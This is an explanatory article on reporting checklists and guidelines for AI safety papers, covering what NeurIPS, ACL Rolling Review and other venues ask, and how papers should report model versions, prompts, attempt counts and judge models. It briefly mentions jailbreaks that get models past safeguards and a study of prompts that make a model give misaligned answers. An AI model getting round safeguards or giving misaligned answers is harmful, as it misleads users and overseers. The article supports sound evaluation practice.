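# Reporting checklists for machine-learning safety papers

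## What is a reporting checklist, and what is it for?

A reporting checklist is a fixed list of questions that authors answer about what their research paper discloses. In machine learning, the questions cover details such as which model the authors tested, what data and settings they used, how certain the results are, what limits them and who paid for the work. Some conferences require answers with every submission. Expert groups have written further checklists for studies of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and for AI companies' reports on their safety tests.

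An invented result shows why anyone bothers. Suppose a paper reports that "the model refuses 94% of harmful requests". A stranger who wanted to rerun the test, or who doubted the number, would need to know:

- Which model the authors tested. A company may change what it sells under one name, so the stranger needs a *model identifier*: the exact name, the version or snapshot, and the access route (a chat website, a programming interface, downloaded weights).
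- What the *system prompt* was, meaning the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's message. One line telling the model to decline anything dangerous might account for much of the 94%.
- Which requests the authors sent, where they got them, and how many there were. If there were 100, the 95% confidence interval, a standard range for sampling error, runs from about 88% to 97%. With 1,000 it runs from about 92% to 95%.
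- The *decoding settings*, such as temperature, which govern how the model picks its next word, and the number of attempts per request. A model that refuses nine times in ten can pass a single-attempt test, and an attacker can simply ask again.
- The *evaluation harness*, which is the software that sends the test items to the model and scores the answers.
- Who or what decided that an answer was a refusal. Often it is a *judge model*, a second language model that scores the first one's answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of such judges, lists five things that produce a judge's score. The tested model's responses are only one of them; the judge's prompt template and the rule for disputed answers are others.
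- If the authors trained the model further, the *hyperparameters*: settings that a researcher chooses and that the model does not learn from data, such as the learning rate.
- Who funded the study, and whether any author works for the company that sells the model.

An *artefact* is anything the study used or produced that others could inspect or rerun, such as prompts, code, data, logs or model weights. A gap in the list may hide a *threat to validity*, a specific reason why the evidence might not support the conclusion. For example, if the judge model counts every reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, even when full instructions for the harmful act follow, then the 94% measures how often the model apologises rather than how often it refuses.

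Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use an almost identical example in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, about HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. They write that a reader needs the prompt set, judging protocol, version identifier and scoring rubric to check the claim, but that typically the prompt set is withheld, the instructions to raters are absent and the threshold is unexplained. This is a position paper, and it gives no count of how many papers have these gaps. There is better evidence that the details matter. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found on all five benchmarks they tried that choices such as prompt template and scoring rule could reverse which of two models scored better.

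### Reproduction and replication

The stranger can check the 94% figure in two ways. *Reproduction* means rerunning the study with its original code, data and settings to see whether the same result appears. Here, the stranger would send the same requests through the same harness to the same snapshot. *Replication* means testing the same claim with independently built code, data or models. For example, the stranger could write new harmful requests, score the answers by a different method, and see whether the model still refuses nearly all of them.

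Reproduction and replication catch different errors. If a bug in the harness counts empty replies as refusals, a reproduction will repeat the bug and return the same 94% refusal rate. A replication would probably expose the bug. But a team that replicates the study and gets 70% cannot immediately tell whether the first team made a mistake or the new requests were harder to refuse. Without a full description of the original test, it may never find out.

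Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, cite a 2019 study by Raff that covered 255 papers and replicated 63.5% of the results. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Pineau and colleagues warn that authors who knew their results were solid may have been more willing to help, so the gap surely overstates the effect of that help. Still, if the help caused even part of the gap, many details needed for replication were missing from the papers, and a list of questions is an easy way to get some of them included.

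Readers should check how papers define the two words before comparing them, because usage has varied. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, aligned its definitions with the usage above only in August 2020, according to *The State of Reproducibility Stamps for Visualization Research Papers* (2024). *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) still reverses them, using "replicability" for the step-by-step copy. Neither word fits some studies of commercial language models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes attempts to repeat published studies after the company had changed the model and when only some of the original materials were available. These attempts fell short of reproduction, and they were not replications either, because nobody built anything independently.

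### What a checklist can and cannot do

The most basic use of a checklist is to make omissions visible. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) compared fifty randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on natural language processing (NLP, the computer processing of human language), with a list of items that a reader would want. None of the fifty reported every item. About 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 8% gave the range of values searched, and 10% the number of trials. A reader could easily miss these gaps in running prose but would notice a blank box on a checklist.

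A recent completed checklist shows the same effect from the author's side. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), a study that used language models to predict people's survey answers, ends with a table of replies to a 14-item checklist. Under model identity, the authors state that they do not report parameter counts and that the model names they used may later point to different versions. From these two disclosures, which fit on one line, anyone planning a reproduction can see where it may fail.

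Checklists are also meant to influence authors before they write the paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they put the questions in the paper template so that authors would see them early. A researcher who learns only on deadline day that they will be asked for the number of runs may not have logged them. Reviewers benefit from having a common list. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is meant to serve as a kind of FAQ, answering questions that reviewers would otherwise have to ask the authors.

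No checklist can show that a study is sound. Even if every item in the list above were disclosed, including the apology-counting judge, the 94% paper's result could still be worthless. The answers could also be false. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who fabricated the results can answer "yes" to every question.

Reporting checklists have a longer history in medicine, where it is common to score papers by the share of items they satisfy. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) object to this practice in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*. Assessors set different thresholds for a good report, such as 70% or 80% adherence, and two papers with the same score may omit different items. They add that, with one exception, the developers of these checklists never tested whether different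 assessors would score the same paper alike. They conclude that the checklists are guidance for writing.

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) draw the line less firmly. In *REFORMS*, a checklist for sciences that use machine learning as a tool, they invite referees to use it to judge whether a study falls short. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because referees still have to judge the answers rather than count ticks. Several REFORMS items ask for a justification as well as a fact, such as why the data represent the population that the claim is about, and a referee can learn something about the study itself from a weak justification.

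### Three kinds of instrument

People use the word "checklist" for instruments that differ in who writes them and in what happens to an author who ignores them.

A conference or journal can make a checklist a condition of submission. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, does this, as does ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. ACL Rolling Review may reject a paper before any reviewer reads it (*desk rejection*) if its checklist answers systematically give neither a section reference nor a justification, but an honest "no" with a reason is acceptable.

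Expert panels write reporting guidelines. Moher, Schulz and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*, define one as a checklist, flow diagram or explicit text, developed by an explicit method, that guides authors in reporting a specific type of research. They regard a consensus process as crucial and set out 18 steps for it. The organisers review the literature, then run a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer successive questionnaires and each round is based on the answers to the last. Up to about 30 people then meet to debate which items are essential. This meeting alone costs around 75,000 Canadian dollars. Panels in machine learning have used simpler processes. The 19 researchers who wrote REFORMS settled its 32 questions through rounds of feedback and a virtual discussion among themselves. A guideline of this kind is not binding until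 a journal, conference or funder adopts it.

Standards for evaluation reports apply to the "model report" or "system card" that an AI company often publishes when it releases a model. This document describes the company's safety tests, and no conference reviews it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for the parts of these reports that cover tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Companies can follow it as they write, and outsiders can use it to grade the finished reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from spring 2025. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

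### From clinical trials to language models

Reporting checklists began in medicine. Efforts to improve reports of randomised trials intensified in the early 1990s and led in 1996 to CONSORT, a list of the minimum that a trial report should contain. Its developers revised it in 2001 and 2010. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current 30-item version, developed after a Delphi survey that began with 317 participants. It opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

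Machine learning adopted reporting checklists late. Pineau and colleagues say their reproducibility checklist was first proposed at the NeurIPS conference in late 2018, in response to recurrent gaps in experimental method, and they name a *Nature* checklist for the life sciences as a major influence. NeurIPS tested the list on the final versions of its 2018 papers and required it for every submission in 2019. Pineau and colleagues did not claim to have settled whether it changed anything. Also in 2019, *Show Your Work* extended the list with items on hyperparameter search, and NLP conferences adopted the result; NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* is one version. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its reproducibility form with a broader paper checklist that added limitations, research ethics and harm to society. ACL Rolling Review based its own list largely on that one, and also drew on the *Show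 Your Work* items and a separate checklist on responsible use of data.

Most of these checklists were written for researchers who had trained the model themselves, and they focus on how the data were split, how long training ran and how many parameters the model had. By the mid-2020s, many researchers were studying models that someone else had trained and that they could reach only through a company's interface, so checklists needed different questions. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 researchers, modelled their checklist on CONSORT. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, they ask for model versions, prompts, interaction logs and a comparison with an open model. In June 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 81 authors in total, published the GUIDE-LLM checklist in *A reporting checklist for large language models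 in behavioural science*. This is the checklist completed for the survey-simulation study, and it also covers research in which the language model is itself the object of study, as it is in most safety work.

### Why safety papers are a special case

Much of this would also apply to a paper about translation software, but safety papers differ first in how people use them. A measurement such as "The model refuses 94% of harmful requests" can be used to support a *safety claim* such as "The model is therefore suitable for release". A safety claim is a statement that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. Vishwarupe and colleagues count a result as a safety claim if the authors use it in the abstract, conclusion or policy implications to argue for a deployment decision, the crossing of a threshold or the adequacy of a safeguard. Companies and regulators may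 act on such a claim long before anyone tries to replicate the result. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols.

Safety researchers also often test closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. This creates an *access asymmetry*, where the researchers have model access, data or computing power that an outside replicator would lack. Results from software engineering suggest that such studies are hard to reproduce. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 papers on language models from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen of the papers had used OpenAI's models and shared artefacts. Only five of those came with enough material to run, and none of the five could be fully reproduced. A developer testing its own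 system may have used an internal version that outsiders will never be able to access. In that case, even a flawless report can only disclose that outsiders cannot reproduce the result.

The last difference is that many safety claims assert that something is absent, such as that the model cannot help a novice build a weapon or that the safeguard has no easy bypass. One working example is enough to show that a bypass exists, and readers can try it themselves, but the only evidence that none exists is the researchers' record of their own failed attempts, so the claim is only as strong as their search was thorough. As McCaslin and colleagues observe, a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may mean that the model lacks the capability, that the testers did too little to draw it out, or that safeguards suppressed it and nobody tried hard to get past them. To tell which explanation is right,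 readers need to know the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the safeguards switched on during the test. These details make up most of the evidence for a claim of absence.

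## What do the conference checklists ask?

A checklist for safety papers should cover the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge model if a safety claim depends on them. The big conferences wrote their checklists for machine learning in general. NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) and AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, require a completed checklist. ICML and ICLR rely on short written statements instead. None of the five asks for the full prompts, a dated model version, details of the judge model or the number of attempts per request.

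### The NeurIPS paper checklist

The NeurIPS checklist has sixteen questions, each with a few lines of guidance. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (Steiner, Jalalvand and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating the plasma inside a fusion device, reproduces the full template with answers for that paper. The wording below follows that copy.

Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. Authors who answer "Yes" should point to the relevant section. "N/A" can mean "not applicable" or "not available", so readers need the justification to know which. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that lack the checklist. The answers don't count towards the page limit, reviewers can see them, and NeurIPS publishes the final version with the paper.

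A "No" is generally not a ground for rejection if the authors give a proper reason. One acceptable reason in the template is that error bars would take too much computation, and Steiner and colleagues gave much the same reason for their "No" on error bars. NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will not take a "No" well on two questions: whether the claims match the paper, and whether a paper with experiments discloses enough to reproduce them.

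It is unclear how much weight the answers carry. NeurIPS tells authors in the template that reviewers will treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers only to "feel free to use" it as a tool.

**Claims, limitations and theory (questions 1 to 3).** Authors state whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope, whether the paper discusses its limitations, and whether every theoretical result has its full assumptions and a complete, correct proof. The guidance adds that claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. For example, researchers who tested 100 English prompts and wrote "the model is safe" in the abstract could not honestly answer "Yes" to question 1. Answering "N/A" to the limitations question means that the paper has none, which few authors could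 defend.

**Reproducibility, code and settings (questions 4 to 6).** Question 4, the broadest on the list, is whether the paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce its main results, as far as it affects the main claims, whether or not the authors release code and data. Authors can satisfy it with detailed instructions, a saved copy of the model or access to a hosted one. For closed models, NeurIPS accepts restricted access, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". The guidance does not cover cases where a company later withdraws the model.

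Question 5 concerns open access to data and code, ideally with the exact command and software environment for each result. NeurIPS will not reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. Steiner and colleagues cannot share their data publicly but answered "Yes" because outsiders can apply for access. Other authors might have answered "No" on the same facts, so the justification is more useful to a reader than the answer. Question 6 covers training and test details such as data splits, hyperparameters and how the authors chose them.

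**Statistics and computing (questions 7 and 8).** Authors should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the main claims. They should explain how they calculated the error bars and which source of variation they capture, such as different random starting points. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend past the possible range. Refusal rates are prone to this problem because they are often near 100%. If a model refuses 99 of 100 requests, the simplest textbook formula gives a 95% interval from 97% to 101%.

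Question 8 covers the hardware, memory and running time for each experiment. NeurIPS also asks whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for example on failed or preliminary runs. This is the closest the sixteen questions come to covering experiments left out of the paper, but authors only have to disclose that the extra computing happened and can leave out what the failed runs found.

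**Ethics, impacts and safeguards (questions 9 to 11).** Authors confirm that the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Under the code, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This clause applies directly to papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Authors also state whether they discuss the work's possible positive and negative effects on society.

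Question 11 covers the safeguards, such as usage agreements or filters, that authors put in place before releasing a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. In a safety paper, it is easy to misread as a question about how well the authors tested the safeguards of somebody else's model. A team that measured a 94% refusal rate and released nothing risky could answer "N/A".

**Licences, new assets and people (questions 12 to 15).** Authors are asked to credit the owners of any code, data or models they used and to state the licence terms. The guidance adds that they should state the version. They are also asked to document anything new they release. If they hired crowdworkers or studied human participants, they are asked to include the full instructions and details of the pay, and to report the risks to participants and any approval from an ethics board.

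**Use of language models (question 16).** NeurIPS added a declaration for research in which a language model was an "important, original, or non-standard component of the core methods". Help with writing, editing or formatting is exempt.

None of the sixteen questions is about funding. NeurIPS collects that information in a separate statement on funding and competing interests, which authors add to the final version after acceptance.

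### The ACL Rolling Review checklist

The ACL Rolling Review checklist has eighteen questions in five lettered sections. Everyone answers section A. Each of the other sections opens with a question about whether it applies, such as "Did you run computational experiments?"

- Section A has two questions, on the limitations of the work and its potential risks.
- Section B has six, on artefacts. Authors state whether they credited the creators, discussed the licence and respected the intended use. They also report whether they checked the data for personal information and offensive content, documented what the data cover (including the language) and gave basic statistics such as the number of test examples.
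- Section C has four, on experiments: model size and computing budget, experimental setup and hyperparameter search, descriptive statistics, and the settings of any existing software packages.
- Section D has five, on human annotators and participants: the instructions they received, their recruitment and pay, consent, ethics review, and their demographic and geographic characteristics.
- Section E has one, on whether authors who used AI assistants included information about that use.

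The ARR checklist requires a section number for each "Yes" and either a reason or the missing information for each "No". ARR can desk-reject submissions that systematically omit these details, while the NeurIPS template lists desk rejection as a penalty only for a missing checklist, so ARR has the firmer rule against careless answers.

ARR's questions about experiments are also more specific. Authors must state whether a reported number is the maximum or average of several runs, or the result of a single run. The computing budget should include every experiment, not just the final ones. Authors who tuned settings by hand until something worked should report those trials too, even the ones they stopped early.

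Some items suit safety research poorly. ARR asks for the number of parameters even for well-known models, but researchers testing a closed model usually cannot find this out. ARR does allow for offensive data, since such content may be part of the research question, as in a set of harmful requests.

### ICML, ICLR and AAAI

The other three conferences differ mainly in how much they leave to the author. The table is based on the calls for papers and author instructions for ICML 2026, ICLR 2027 and AAAI 2027.

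| | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 | AAAI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting checklist | None | None | Required; reviewers see it |
| Reproducibility statement | None, but reproducibility counts in the decision | Recommended, one paragraph | Covered by the checklist; reproducibility counts in the decision |
| Code | Encouraged; availability counts in the decision | Encouraged | Expected with the submission; promises of later release do not count |
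| Ethics or impact statement | Required; a stock sentence is allowed | Recommended where the work raises ethical questions | Optional, within the page limit |
| Help from AI | Encouraged to explain notable uses in the research | Statement required | AI systems cannot be authors or citable sources |

Some of these requirements are less demanding than they appear. ICML supplies a stock impact statement that says the work has many potential consequences and none needs highlighting. Authors may use it verbatim where the ethical issues are well established. ICLR's recommended reproducibility statement should point to where the paper, appendix or code gives the details needed to reproduce a result, not contain those details itself.

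ICML is stricter than NeurIPS about when authors must disclose financial conflicts. Its *Peer-review Ethics* requires disclosure at submission, for instance if a company paid for an evaluation of its own product. Reviewers normally do not see the disclosure, but the programme chairs do and may pass on relevant details.

AAAI is the strictest of the three on reproducibility. It distributes the current checklist in its author kit. The list that AAAI (2025) published for the 2026 conference had 28 questions, grouped under general matters, theory, datasets and computational experiments. Authors choose from answers such as "yes", "partial" and "no", without having to explain them. Several questions are more specific than any at NeurIPS. They cover the number of runs behind each result, the number of values tried for each hyperparameter, and how authors set the random seeds (the numbers that fix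 a program's random choices). The 2026 list also had authors state whether they would publish their code and new datasets. For 2027, AAAI has told reviewers to assume that anything missing from the submission will never be published.

### What a safety paper could still leave out

The invented 94% paper could include honest answers to all three checklists and still leave a reader without the four details that matter most for checking the number.

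None of the checklists has a question about prompts. The closest are the broad NeurIPS question on reproducibility and the AAAI questions on code and new datasets. A set of harmful requests written for the study would count as a new dataset. A system prompt stored in the code would be released with it, but one typed into a web page would not. Both NeurIPS and ARR call for the full text of the instructions given to human participants, so a team that pays crowdworkers to label refusals has to answer a question about its wording, while a team that uses a language model for the same job does not.

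The checklists cover the model version only in passing. NeurIPS mentions versions in its guidance on licences, and ARR in its guidance on citing the creators of artefacts. AAAI's 2026 list covers the versions of software libraries. An author could satisfy any of these by giving only the model's product name. None of the lists has a question about how researchers accessed the model either, although the same model may behave differently on a chat website and through a programming interface.

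ARR's checklist comes closest to covering the judge model. Authors who used an existing package for evaluation should report the "implementation, model, and parameter settings". This would cover a judge that came with a published evaluation harness, but probably not a judge prompt that the authors wrote themselves. At NeurIPS, a judge model might count as an important component of the method under question 16, but many authors would call it routine and answer "N/A". AAAI's question about formally describing the metric can be satisfied without identifying the judge, because "the share of requests refused" is a formal definition that leaves open who decided what counted as a refusal.

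The number of attempts is the most ambiguous of the four. AAAI's question about runs and ARR's question about whether a result is a maximum, an average or from a single run both concern repetitions of an experiment, but a safety test can involve many attempts within one run. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Researchers who tried each request once and researchers who tried each one ten times could both truthfully report "one run".

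The NeurIPS question on reproducibility already covers all of this for authors who know which details matter, since nobody can rerun the test without them. But a checklist is meant to help authors who don't know, and the gaps that *Show Your Work* found suggest that authors leave out a good deal when nobody prompts them.

A better argument for keeping the lists general is that NeurIPS has to cover papers on theorems and fusion plasma as well as chatbots, so extra questions would waste many authors' time. ARR's format could avoid this problem. If a section opened with "Did you test a language model?", authors who hadn't could answer "No" and skip the rest. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to add questions of this sort for safety claims.

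### Disclosing help from AI

The conferences also have rules on using AI as a research assistant. These matter for safety papers because researchers may have used a model to write the evaluation harness, suggest test prompts or interpret the results.

Conference rules on language models have changed quickly. ICML at first prohibited text generated by language models in 2023, then clarified that authors could use them to edit their own writing, according to *Generative AI Policies under the Microscope* (2024), a survey of computer science conferences. Many of the surveyed conferences had no policy. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) responded to complaints about machine-written papers and reviews by restating its policy that authors must disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the output. NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI bar AI systems from authorship.

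ICLR now has the most detailed rules. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI use for tasks including proposing hypotheses, designing experiments or commenting on their design, generating synthetic data, helping with proofs, implementing methods and interpreting results. Authors also list which of these tasks they did *not* use AI for, and describe how they checked the work, for example by having two authors test the code. The policy recommends disclosing AI use for other tasks, including drafting text, searching the literature and suggesting experimental parameters.

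The line between compulsory and recommended items is not always clear. An AI-written evaluation harness, for example, arguably falls under both "implement methods", which is compulsory, and "create or edit software code", which is only recommended.

The same behaviour can therefore require disclosure at one conference and not at another. Suppose a researcher has a model propose a hypothesis and design the refusal test for it. ICLR requires disclosure of both. ARR's question covers AI assistants in research, coding or writing, so the researcher must describe the help or justify leaving it out. ICML only encourages an explanation. At NeurIPS, disclosure depends on whether the researcher considers the help an important part of the core method, and the handbook exempts "basic code assistance". Steiner and colleagues answered "No" to the NeurIPS question but still disclosed in the justification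 that Claude Code, an AI programming tool, had helped with the implementation and that they had reviewed the code.

ICLR's sample statement has no place to name the AI system used. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosure. The paper opens with an example that names the model (GPT-5.6 Sol), lists what it did, such as finding sources and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human did all the writing. The example is only two sentences long, so a statement can name the system and still be brief.

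Authors may have a more practical reason not to disclose AI use. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, examined 15 policy documents from 10 major publishers and AI conferences and found that they rarely tell reviewers how to interpret a disclosure. A reviewer who dislikes AI assistance can mark down authors who admit to it, while those who hide it avoid the penalty. NeurIPS and ARR instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and a similar instruction for AI use would be easy to add.

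In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, a perspective article published in *PLOS Biology* on 3 December, Trattner (2026) points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, so even a frank disclosure may omit what a reader needs. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work so that others can check those choices. The concern is that AI systems now help researchers decide what to study.

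The timing of the record matters in a safety evaluation. Suppose an AI assistant tries twenty versions of a refusal test and recommends one, and the authors report only that one. "We used AI to help design the experiments" would be true and would satisfy most of the rules above, but a reader would not know that nineteen other versions existed or what they showed. A note made that day could list all twenty. Months later, the authors may not remember them, or may never have looked closely at the ones the assistant discarded. The record would still depend on the authors' honesty, since they would keep it themselves.

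## What should a paper say about its models and prompts?

Two guidelines for studies of language models cover most of the details that the conference checklists miss. GUIDE-LLM is for behavioural and social scientists, and Baltes and colleagues wrote theirs for software engineers, but nearly every item also applies to a refusal test.

### How experts chose the items

Feuerriegel and colleagues developed GUIDE-LLM through a two-round Delphi exercise, with the voting threshold registered in advance. A core team of ten drafted 29 candidate items. In autumn 2025, 68 experts rated each from −2 ("strongly exclude") to +2 ("strongly include"). The team dropped environmental impact, the only item with a negative average, and merged overlapping items, which left 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item, with no option to abstain. Fourteen items got the required majority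 of more than two-thirds.

The experts voted unanimously to include the exact model name and version, and all but one voted to include exact prompts. Conversation transcripts got 53 of 80 votes, one too few to pass, and the reasons behind the prompt design got only 29. All eight items that failed remain on the online form as optional. Several experts told the core team informally that they had voted against items they valued because those items would not apply to most studies, so "optional" doesn't necessarily mean "unimportant" for a safety paper.

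The votes measure agreement among the panel, and nobody tested whether the items make studies easier to reproduce. The panel also had little influence over which items it voted on, because the core team discarded the few new ones that experts suggested. Participants received co-authorship. Of the 80 participants, 68 were based in North America or Europe, even after the team recruited 12 more experts to widen the panel.

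The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues grew out of a session at a 2024 research meeting in Barcelona. The group held no vote, but each of the 22 authors had to read the full text and endorse every recommendation. The guidelines separate what a study *must* do from what it *should* do. Researchers may depart from a "should", but they should briefly explain any departure that could weaken the study.

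| Item | GUIDE-LLM (share of experts in favour) | Baltes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of use | Core (100%) | Must |
| Access route | Core (85%) | Should; must say whether local or cloud if timing matters |
| Decoding settings | Core (94%) | Must for settings the researchers chose; should for defaults |
| Full prompts | Core (99%) | Must |
| System prompt | Core (88%) | Must, as far as the researchers can see it |
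| How the prompts were developed | Optional (36%) | Should |
| Tools and surrounding software | No separate item | Must |
| Code for the model calls | Core (85%) | Should, where legal |
| Transcripts | Optional (66%) | Should; must in studies of how people use models |
| Human check of outputs | Core (85%) | Should; must justify replacing people with a model |
| Comparison with another model | Optional (49%) | Should, using an open-weight model |

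GUIDE-LLM's seven other core items cover the purpose of using the model, the degree of human oversight, customisation such as fine-tuning (further training), memory between sessions, personal data, any processing of the outputs, and funding.

### Why a product name is not a model identifier

GUIDE-LLM has separate items for the model's identity and the access route. The name "ChatGPT" doesn't identify a model, because the product has run several, each with dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Llama models with the same version number come in different sizes. The access route matters too, because a company may add different system prompts or safety filters to its website and its programming interface.

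Companies also offer *aliases*, names that point to whichever version the company currently chooses. If the company repoints an alias, the researcher's code will still run but reach a different model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of machine-written explanations of charts, includes a completed GUIDE-LLM form that handles this about as well as anyone could. It lists the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, the snapshot date of 27 March 2025 and an access period from March to June. It also discloses that the authors used the ChatGPT website, where the system prompt is hidden. The company could repoint an alias during an access period that long. Readers can use the dates to decide which period to check for a change, but they can't tell from the dates whether one happened.

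Providers also sometimes withdraw a model before a study is finished. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models how they would feel about winning or losing money. The researchers wanted to include llama-3.1-405b, but the provider withdrew it before the main data collection. The paper instead reports answers collected earlier with a slightly different prompt, and labels those results preliminary. Llama's weights are public, but the researchers had used a hosted service, and few university groups have the hardware to run a model with 405 billion parameters.

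Even a dated model version can change. Baltes and colleagues cite research showing that unannounced changes behind commercial interfaces alter outputs over time. OpenAI has supplied a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration behind an answer. A new fingerprint shows that the configuration has changed, but researchers cannot go back to the old one. Researchers who run a model themselves can report a checksum, a short code calculated from the model file, which others can use to confirm that they have the same file.

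GUIDE-LLM's instructions recommend completing the form during the research, with separate answers for each model.

### Settings, prompts and conversation history

A paper should distinguish the decoding settings the researchers requested from those the provider applied. *The psychophysics of affect* reports a requested temperature of 0.5 for every model. Two of the models accept only 1.0, and the documentation for a third lists its temperature as fixed. The service that passed on the requests doesn't report the temperature applied, so the paper can say only that these three models may have run at a different one.

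A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature is set to zero, which makes it always pick the likeliest next word. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change one word, and then everything after it. Baltes and colleagues warn researchers against relying on this setting to get identical answers. GUIDE-LLM's item on settings therefore also covers the number of runs.

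Baltes and colleagues require the complete set of prompts in the supplementary material and representative examples in the paper. If the researchers used a template, they must say which parts were fixed and which varied. If code assembled the prompts, they must document the code or its rules. They must also say whether the prompts contained worked examples and, if so, how they chose them. A paper should reproduce its prompts exactly, because small formatting changes can change a model's score. *The psychophysics of affect*, for example, reproduces a missing space between two sentences because the models received the prompt that way.

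Baltes and colleagues describe less demanding guidelines from human-computer interaction (Navarro and colleagues), under which authors disclose prompts according to how central they are to the paper's claims. This makes little difference for a refusal test, because the system prompt, the requests and the judge's prompt are all central.

The guidelines disagree more about whether a paper should explain how the researchers developed their prompts. GUIDE-LLM's panel rejected by a wide margin an item on the reasons for a prompt's design. Baltes and colleagues recommend explaining how the prompts were developed and suggest a changelog, but they tell reviewers not to expect a reason for every word. TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for medical studies reproduced in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), has an item on which data the researchers used to develop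 their prompts. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a framework for literature reviews done with AI, covers failed attempts that affected the final method.

The case for reporting prompt development in safety papers is stronger than the GUIDE-LLM vote suggests. A reader who sees only the final system prompt can't tell whether the researchers picked it for its score, and the same problem arises with the discarded versions of the refusal test. A list of the prompts tried, with the score for each, would let the reader check and would take almost no effort to include.

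Conversation history is easy to overlook because the researchers didn't write it. GUIDE-LLM has items on whether a study used separate calls or one continuing chat, and whether the model kept memory between sessions. In *The psychophysics of affect*, kimi-k2.5 accepted favourable gambles 94% of the time when each came in a separate call, but 74% of the time when the prompt included its earlier answers. A model that has just refused nine requests in the same chat may likewise treat the tenth differently than it would in a separate call.

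The surrounding software matters most for agents, models that take a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Baltes and colleagues require a summary of the available tools and a description that separates the model's output from what the tools did. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether an agent failed to complete a harmful task because the model refused or because the browser crashed. They also recommend publishing a log of every tool call and the full tool descriptions, whose wording and order influence which tool the model picks. GUIDE-LLM accepts an agent's source code or configuration files when reporting every prompt word for word would be impractical.

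Researchers must also describe the evaluation harness if it does more than pass items to the model. If they use a published benchmark, they must give its version and disclose any changes to it.

### The judge model needs its own entry

Checklists are only beginning to cover judge models. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on medical evidence, filled out the checklists for two reporting guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM, and found that neither had a dedicated item for automated judges or agent harnesses. ItReported the judges and harnesses in full anyway. GUIDE-LLM has no such item either, but it counts evaluating outputs as a use of a language model, so an author who follows it would report the judge's own version, settings, prompt and human validation. *PRISMA-LLM* has an explicit item for the judge's version, scoring rubric, human labels and checks of agreement.

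Baltes and colleagues require the criteria, scales and examples in the judge's prompt, and recommend comparing a sample of its verdicts with those of human experts. They also warn that two judge models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison well. It tested whether examples of bad advice in a prompt lead a model to give bad answers to unrelated questions, using claude-opus-4.8 as the judge. People labelled 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.92 between the human labellers and 0.87 between the humans and the judge. The judge flagged 85% of the answers that the humans considered misaligned and about 1% of the others.

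One person then checked 80 more answers, mostly from follow-up experiments. This person confirmed all 14 answers that the judge had flagged as bad but found another 20 that it had missed. The sample included borderline cases, so the judge's usual miss rate is probably lower. Even so, a paper should say which answers humans checked, because a judge that does well on one experiment can miss more than half of the failures in another.

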